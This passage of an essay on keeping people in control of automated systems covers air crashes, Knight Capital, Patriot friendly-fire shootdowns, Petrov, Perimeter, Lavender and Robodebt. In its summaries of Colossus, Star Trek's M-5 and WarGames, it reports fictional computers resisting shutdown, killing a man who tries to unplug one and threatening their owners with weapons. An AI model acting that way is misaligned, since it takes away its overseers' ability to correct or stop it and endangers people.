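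The next crew did not learn this. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light, but not the shaking column, the runaway trim or the cut-out switches, which somebody returned to their normal position. The engineer in Jakarta therefore cleaned part of the airspeed system and released the aircraft. Boeing had designed the MAX to display a message when the two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator in the cockpit, and Lion Air had not chosen that option. Boeing discovered the error, decided it did not endanger flights and planned to correct it in the next software update. KNKT concluded that if the message had appeared, the crew would most likely have reported the disagreement, which would have led engineers to the sensor.

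After the accident, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded crews about the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor failure and crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew did use the switches. The switches stopped MCAS, but the pilots then had to turn the trim wheel by hand, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard for them to turn. They seem to have reconnected the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

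Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Boeing described three main changes to MCAS. It would turn on only if both sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and it could never push so hard that pilots could not overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also promised to update its manuals and training. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The other two changes matter more when a fault affects both sensors. In the old design, each activation added to the last unless the pilots cancelled it, so a few corrections by the first officer that were too short were enough to lose the aircraft. The new limits would let a crew who had not yet understood the problem hold the nose up while they thought about it.

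### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, the SEC, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in a morning.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so the program no longer stopped when an order was complete.

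The main events on 1 August 2012 were:

- 8:01. An internal system sends the first of 97 e-mails that mention an error with Power Peg. Staff do not normally read these messages, and nobody acts on them.
- 9:30. The market opens and the faulty server begins sending orders. Senior staff see a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts.
- During the next 45 minutes. Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. In one attempt to fix it, they remove the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which starts Power Peg on those as well.
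- About 10:15. The orders stop. From 212 customer orders, Knight has made 4 million trades.

The timing condition from the first section was

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Senior staff at Knight saw the problem around the market opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. If the eventual loss of $460 million built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute and would have had to stop the orders within ten minutes to keep the loss below $100 million.

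If harm is defined as passing Knight's own limit, a person would have had no time to prevent it. The account where the shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, a total of $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At that pace, it passed the limit in less than a second. Only an automatic block could have enforced the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to one. The program that staff used to watch the firm's positions did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

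Knight had far more time to act on the e-mails. They began at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, so even a team that needed 45 minutes to find and remove the fault could have finished before trading began. The first condition Knight failed to meet was therefore noticing the problem. After 9:30, the staff failed to identify the cause in time, but they could have disconnected the system from the market without knowing it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect the system. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' trading, and a technician without clear instructions might well hesitate to do that for a fault he hoped to fix in a minute.

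The year before, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing safeguards and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) said the fine was the first penalty under a rule that requires firms to control the risks of their market access.

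### Southwest Airlines

In late December 2022, a winter storm disrupted flights across the United States. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights by the end of the month and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation. The department later imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline.

- 21 to 24 December. The storm forces cancellations at several of Southwest's busiest airports, leaving crews and aircraft in the wrong places.
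- 25 and 26 December. The weather improves, but cancellations continue. Crew members wait on the telephone, some for hours, to tell the company where they are.
- 27 to 29 December. Southwest flies only about a third of its schedule so that it can put crews and aircraft back in position.
- 30 December. It returns to a nearly normal schedule.

Southwest normally used software to reassign crews after a disruption. Its managers later said the software had worked as designed but could not keep up with so many late changes. Schedulers tried instead to match crews to flights by hand, but new cancellations often made their solutions useless before they had finished.

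Suppose schedulers can repair 40 crew assignments an hour by hand, but cancellations break 60. After a day, they are 24 × 20 = 480 assignments behind. If the airline cuts its schedule by two-thirds and only 20 assignments now break each hour, the schedulers can clear the backlog in another day. Southwest's staff knew that something was wrong and broadly why, but the fallback condition failed because repairing assignments by hand was too slow for an airline of that size.

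### Whose failure was it?

| Case | Time available | First condition to fail | What could have restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Under a minute before the stall | Judging the problem | Keeping the aircraft level |
| Lion Air 610 | About 11 minutes | Judging the problem | Using the cut-out switches |
| Ethiopian 302 | About six minutes | Carrying on without the electric trim | A trim wheel the pilots could turn |
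| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of warnings, then 45 of losses | Noticing the warnings | Disconnecting from the market |
| Southwest | Several days | Carrying on without the software | Flying a smaller schedule |

The Air France, Lion Air and Knight staff all tried to understand a fault when a simpler action would have given them more time. The Air France pilots could have held the aircraft level without knowing about the ice, and the Lion Air pilots could have switched off the electric trim without having heard of MCAS. A designer can prepare for this by giving people one safe action that works for many faults and training them to take it before they diagnose anything. This is easier for a trading firm, which can stop trading, than for an airline crew, who have to keep flying.

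Looking at how other competent people did in the same position helps separate a person's mistake from a failure of design or training. BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. None of the crews appears to have followed the official procedure, and four did not recognise the problem. When every crew leaves out a procedure, the fault probably lies with those who wrote it or taught it. But all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, so the long pull-up on flight 447 was unusual. On another flight, in 2003, both pilots also pulled up hard when the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

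The Lion Air pilots made mistakes that a better-coordinated crew might have avoided. However, the crew before them succeeded with the help of a third pilot, and an aircraft certified for two pilots should not need a third. The Lion Air pilots' task was already harder before they took off because Boeing had chosen to rely on one sensor and the pilots lacked information about MCAS. At Knight, a technician missed a server, an ordinary slip that the firm could have caught by asking a colleague to check. Southwest's schedulers may have made no important mistakes.

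### What the disasters leave out

Investigators study crashes in far more detail than flights that land safely. The 13 successful crews are known mainly because BEA searched for similar events after flight 447. Adding that flight and the one in 2003 makes 15 cases, one of which ended in a crash. The true proportion of crashes may be lower, because crews who recover quickly may report little, as the Lion Air captain did in the log. KNKT also cites Boeing's records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's control column started shaking during or soon after take-off. The crews returned to the airport on 18 of these flights, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five. The outcome of the remaining flight is unknown.

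The crew of Qantas flight 72 recovered from a fault that resembled those in both the Air France and the MAX accidents. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings of the wings' angle to the air. The flight computers reacted by pushing the nose down sharply, and did so again less than three minutes later. The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and more than 100 were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew responded quickly and appropriately. The pilots levelled the aircraft after each dive, stopped relying on the automatic systems, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia about 50 minutes after the first dive.

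Their skill mattered, but so did the time they had. The aircraft was flying at 37,000 feet and lost less than 700 feet in each dive, and the false commands lasted only seconds. The Lion Air crew, by contrast, were near 5,000 feet, and MCAS kept reactivating.

Studying disasters also leaves out the accidents that automation prevents. Nobody investigates a flight on which the autopilot held altitude while a tired pilot was distracted, or a warning system kept two aircraft from colliding, but the overall safety record includes these flights. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, which includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in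 2024.

Automation deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, since engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training also improved. Airbus's own statistics show the lowest rate of fatal accidents for the newest generation of airliners, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. That comparison overstates the benefit of automation if newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines with better maintenance.

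With 4.5 billion boardings a year, the passenger death risk of 1968–77 would mean about 12,900 deaths, compared with about 330 at the more recent rate. If automation accounts for even a tenth of the difference, it prevents about 1,250 deaths a year, more than twice as many as died in the Air France 447, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 crashes combined.

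## Who is in control when weapons decide faster than people?

A trading firm can disconnect from the market while it looks for a fault, and a pilot can often hold the aircraft level. An air defence crew has no equally safe choice. Holding fire may let an incoming missile kill the people they are guarding, but firing may kill the pilot of a friendly aircraft. The enemy also tries to leave them as little time as possible. Armed forces therefore began handing parts of the decision to machines during the Cold War, while film and television writers imagined how people might lose control of such weapons.

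### Protection that works against the owner

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president then learns that the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine, which will wipe out life on earth if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the machine. He asks how it can go off automatically and yet be impossible to switch off. His adviser, Dr Strangelove, replies that this is the whole idea, because an automatic process "rules out human meddling".

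Lindley (2009) explains why a country might build a doomsday machine. A country that threatens to destroy the world is threatening suicide, so an enemy may doubt that any leader would go through with it. The country can make the threat believable by seeming irrational or by making retaliation automatic. Unlike Knight Capital, which lost control of its trading system by accident, the builders of a doomsday machine give up control on purpose, because a leader who could cancel the retaliation might do so.

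This reasoning proves less than Strangelove thinks. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 1,000 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worthwhile only if

10(1 – q) > 1,000q

which means that *q* must be below about 1 per cent. A leader who would probably lose her nerve, but has a 5 per cent chance of retaliating, is enough to deter this attacker. Making retaliation certain adds little, and it means that one false alarm or one mad general can end the world.

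In the film, the Americans' own precautions make the attack hard to stop. The general can order an attack by himself because planners feared that the Soviet Union might kill the president first. The bombers' radios reject any message without a secret prefix, so that an enemy cannot send a false recall. Both precautions are sensible, but together they let the general start a war that the president cannot stop until somebody works out the prefix. Even then, a bomber with a damaged radio flies on and sets off the doomsday machine. The machine did not deter the attack because the Soviet government had not yet announced it.

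*Fail Safe*, another 1964 film, shows how people can stay in the loop without being in control. An equipment fault sends American bombers towards Moscow, and the crew's relatives plead with them over the radio to turn back. The airmen could do so, but the air force has trained them to ignore such appeals. The essay *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* describes them as an extension of a faulty technological system.

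In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear weapons. He seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences, so that no enemy can reach it. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer and demands a permanent link with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles, and the governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet target. Forbin's colleagues then try to disable the warheads secretly during maintenance, but Colossus notices and explodes two missiles in their silos. Unlike Jack Williamson's humanoids, which needed superhuman strength to stop anyone from changing their instructions, Colossus needs only the weapons its owners gave it, because it can use them to threaten its owners as well as their enemies.

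In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), people are only testing a computer called the M-5. Green's *The Ultimate Computer* (2006) recounts that the M-5 is supposed to run a starship so that people need not face danger. It mistakes an ore freighter for a threat and destroys it. Captain Kirk tries to override the computer but fails, and it protects itself with a force field. When a crewman tries to unplug it, the M-5 kills him and starts drawing power directly from the ship's engines, according to the *Star Trek Re-watch* (2010). Doux Reviews' *Star Trek* (2011) quotes the ship's doctor as remarking that the computer has "no off switch."

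The M-5 then fires at full power on four ships that have come for a mock battle. Its inventor had copied part of his own mind into it, and it stops fighting once Kirk convinces it that it has committed murder. The other ships are about to destroy Kirk's ship in return. TrekCore describes how he leaves it undefended, gambling that they will not fire. He survives because a person on the other side can still decide to hold fire.

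*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which some missile officers refuse to launch, so the military replaces the officers with a computer. A teenager breaks into it and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer shows a simulated Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, and a general nearly retaliates before learning that the bases supposedly under attack are unharmed. The computer keeps trying to launch real missiles. Nobody dares switch it off, because the computers in the silos are designed to retaliate even if an enemy destroys NORAD, and they would treat a shutdown as a sign that this had happened and launch.

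### What did WarGames change?

*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

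Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists already knew about the danger. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, and he later told the film's writers that their plot was plausible. Some officers left a telephone line open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected that other countries could eventually do the same to the United States. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

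The government was also revising a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, according to a CIA note that came with a draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The working group rewriting the policy first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. The note describes the addition of computers as a significant change in scope. The dates fit Kaplan's account, but they do not prove that officials would have left computers out if Reagan had watched something else.

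The film's warning about taking people out of the loop had less visible effect. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls meeting General James Hartinger, the head of NORAD, who liked the message and complained that the Defense Department kept trying to remove people to move faster. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, credits the film with putting more people back in the loop. But the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with interception and unauthorised access and does not cover who or what may launch a weapon.

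Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screening, told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before and did not change them because of films. The film did influence debate on computer crime. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in the same article that congressional committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. Congress also overrode part of NSDD-145 because it would have let the NSA oversee the security of private computers.

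### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses a radar, a computer and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Baum and Laux would call the first a gate and the second a switch.

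Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew and the computer was more likely to misidentify something. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But during the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step. The army came to trust the automatic mode and reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

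In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for a signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, received none and fired, killing the two airmen.

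The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure.
- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and was much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.
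- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider situation in the air.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

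The British inquiry also says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal contact with headquarters. In the inquiry's account, the crew launched the missile. An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running the systems manually instead of automatically. A person would then have to approve each shot, but someone who sees the same wrong label, has no other information and has learned to trust the computer may still approve it.

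After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile, searching for its target, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

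The officer had full authority to decide whether to fire, but he either did not know or did not remember that his order would cause the launchers to fire. The standby setting let people prevent firing, but taking the launchers off standby was also the normal way to get them ready. A separate command for firing would have let him prepare the launchers without committing to fire.

An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold them responsible, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database.

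The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, and probably destroyed them all. None caused damage or deaths. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, and the system had to avoid mistaking any of those aircraft for an enemy.

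Suppose Patriot recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. It would then make about two mistakes (41,000 ÷ 20,000), and the share of its engagements aimed at friendly aircraft would be

2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18 per cent

This matches the rate reported by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The calculation is rough because some flights passed many batteries and others passed none, but it helps explain how a very accurate system can be dangerous to trust. Patriot would identify 99.995 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet almost one in five of its missile reports would be wrong. The crew needed to know the second figure because they had to decide how to respond to a report.

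If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements, and the same software would have deserved much more trust. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but suited the 2003 war poorly. It recommended more operator control and better identification of friendly aircraft. The army had known about the identification problem from earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

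A crew should also consider how much harm each mistake would cause. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to stop a missile might cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. If *p* is the chance that the target is a missile, firing saves lives on average when

p × deaths from the missile > (1 – p) × deaths in the aircraft

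If a missile would kill 1,000 people and an aircraft carries two, firing is better whenever *p*, the probability that the target is a missile, is above 0.2 per cent. A battery crew could therefore be right to fire at something that is almost certainly a friendly aircraft. But the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they saw a missile heading for their own battery, not for a city. If such a missile would have killed ten people, they should have fired only when *p* was above about 17 per cent.

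The formula also leaves out a third choice, which is to wait. A crew with a minute to decide may be able to use part of it to see whether the target changes course. MIT OpenCourseWare gives flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The crew has less time than this to decide, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the target.

Hawley thinks crews often cannot use even the time they have. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

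### Petrov's false alarm

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

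Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even.

Petrov had to report within minutes, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and the country's leaders needed time to respond. He still had longer than the Patriot crew, and better grounds for doubt. The Patriot crew had learned to trust their computer, and their one independent check, for an identification signal, seemed to confirm its mistake.

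Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed on the warning as genuine, senior officers might still have rejected it when radar showed nothing, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war alone, as some people say he did. His story also depends heavily on his own memories. If the attack had been real, his doubts would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to react. His case shows that a person can reject a false alarm when given time and outside evidence, but not how often other officers would have done so.

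### Was Perimeter a doomsday machine?

Soviet leaders feared that an American attack might kill them before they could order retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists, citing David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), says the Soviet Union tested a partially automated system called Perimeter in November 1984. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand".

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, described how it was meant to work. Leaders would activate it during a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military leadership. If the system detected explosions and could not reach anyone at headquarters, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing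 orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

According to Yarynich, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Other former officials, interviewed after the Cold War, gave conflicting accounts, and some described a system that could launch without anyone's approval. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot inspect it. The better-documented account describes a system that leaves the final step to people.

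Even so, it is unclear how much those officers could control. They would provide a real check if they could consider whether the sensors might be wrong, but if their orders were to launch whenever three lights came on, they would be closer to the bomber crews in *Fail Safe*. Cut off from headquarters, they would also have little outside evidence and no one to ask whether the war had already ended.

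Perimeter arguably made accidental war less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, but one who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether the warning is false. Automating part of the retaliation would therefore have given people more time for the earlier and more important decision. The Soviet Union could have had this benefit while keeping Perimeter secret, whereas Strangelove's machine was useless unless the enemy knew about it. The benefit would exist only if leaders actually waited and the system did not mistake an accident combined with a communications failure for a war.

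### Twenty seconds for each target

Anonymous Israeli officers have claimed that the people checking targets in Gaza also had very little time, even though they were not facing an incoming missile. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

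According to the report, officers had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed widespread use of Lavender's results early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that he added only a stamp of approval.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take about 20 people a year of full-time work. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and checking that the target was a man would miss every mistake involving a civilian man. A longer review would help only if the officer had access to other evidence.

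The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its procedures required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts differ on what officers did with the database's output. A hurried unit can skip a full examination that written rules require, so the rules alone do not disprove the officers' claims. But six anonymous people cannot establish what happened across a whole army. They may have seen only one unit or the first weeks of the war, and readers cannot judge their motives or examine the records they described. Records of when officers opened each file, what evidence they looked at and how often they rejected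 a target could help settle the matter, but the Israeli military has not made such records public.

If the officers are right, the pressure on them came mainly from their own commanders, who demanded more targets. Unlike a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile, a commander who wants to bomb a suspected militant at home can usually wait an hour for somebody to check the suspect's identity, though the suspect may move in the meantime.

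### When people are too slow

The case for automatic missile defence is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Suppose 40 missiles will land within four minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each interception. She can approve only 12, and the other 28 get through. Adding operators helps only if they can divide the targets without confusion. Hawley, despite his criticisms of Patriot, accepts that defenders clearly need a high level of automation against such an attack. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere and make the defence worse.

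Machines may also prevent some human mistakes. In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Software that pointed out this contradiction might have saved the passengers. This supports giving people better warnings, but it does not show that the computer should have decided whether to fire, since the computer might have made different mistakes.

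Designers can give people some control without requiring them to approve every shot. Commanders could allow automatic fire only for a few minutes, in a small area with no friendly aircraft, and only at targets moving like ballistic missiles. Hawley criticised Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators could influence it. Limits based on the type of target would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the area protects them even when the computer's classification is wrong.

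### Who sets the limits in 2026?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them, though the 2023 version exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massive attacks.

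This exemption fits the case for missile defence, but "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hawley complained about an earlier requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials would say they had met it even if they had little more than somebody sitting at the console. A stricter rule could specify how much time and evidence the operator must have, and require the military to test whether operators stop wrong engagements.

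In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier could set such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

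The Pentagon held that the law and the government should determine how the armed forces fight, and that a private company should not have a veto. This concern is reasonable, because voters can replace a government but not a company's managers. If an army came to depend on Claude, its supplier could also forbid something the army needed to do in a crisis. But Anthropic knew a lot about how its model failed, and a supplier's refusal can stop a weapon before anyone has to catch its mistakes in combat. The company's limit protects people only from its own product, though, since the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

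Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many want a binding agreement that would ban some of these weapons and restrict others. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and limiting where and for how long others may operate. The United States and Russia have opposed a new binding treaty, and American officials have argued that the law of war already applies.

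In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining, but the resolution did not ban them. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement that most support. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026, and negotiators had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of one. Even a treaty that required a person to approve every attack would be hard to enforce, because a weapon such as Patriot looks the same from outside whether a person approves each shot or it fires automatically.

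## What happens to people judged by an official computer system?

The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to find the computer's mistake, but the benefit agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and the British Post Office, had months or years. These organizations relied on computer systems when they wrongly accused people of cheating or owing money, and they continued to do so after the accused complained.

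The accused saw the errors first, because they knew what they had earned or how much cash was in the safe. But they had no control over the system, whereas people who see a fault in a cockpit or a trading firm usually can reach the controls. The officials who could change the system heard about the errors through separate complaints from people they already suspected.

### How Robodebt created debts

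From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. People reported their income to the benefits office each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office had income totals for longer periods, sometimes a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the person's reports.

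Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and correctly reports that she earns nothing in the second half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She receives the full A$500 for 13 fortnights.

If the tax record shows only A$26,000 for the year, the system assumes she earned A$1,000 in each of its 26 fortnights. On that income her benefit would have been A$500 – 0.5 × (A$1,000 – A$100) = A$50. She therefore appears to have received too much in every fortnight without work, and her debt is

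13 × (A$500 – A$50) = A$5,850

The cook owes nothing. But a waiter who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same tax record and would owe money. A mismatch was therefore a good reason to ask questions, but not proof of a debt. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits do casual or seasonal work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the later public inquiry added that averaging is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

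When the figures differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct them. If the person did not supply enough evidence by the deadline, the system used the averages to calculate a debt. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved a first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Unlike the cook, some of these people turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken, after officials recalculated their debts from real pay records. The 433,000 figure therefore shows how many people faced unlawful claims, but not how often the system calculated the wrong amount.

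### Three more systems

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Bugs in Horizon could make money seem to be missing when it was not. One bug, found at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, could record a single cash transfer several times. If a branch receives £8,000 and the system records it four times, the accounts show £24,000 more than the safe contains.

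To keep trading, a subpostmaster whose cash did not match the accounts had to pay the difference or declare that the two matched. Making that false declaration was false accounting, so a software fault could lead someone to commit a real offence. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people and prosecutors wrongly charged about 1,000. Some went to prison. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), the public inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

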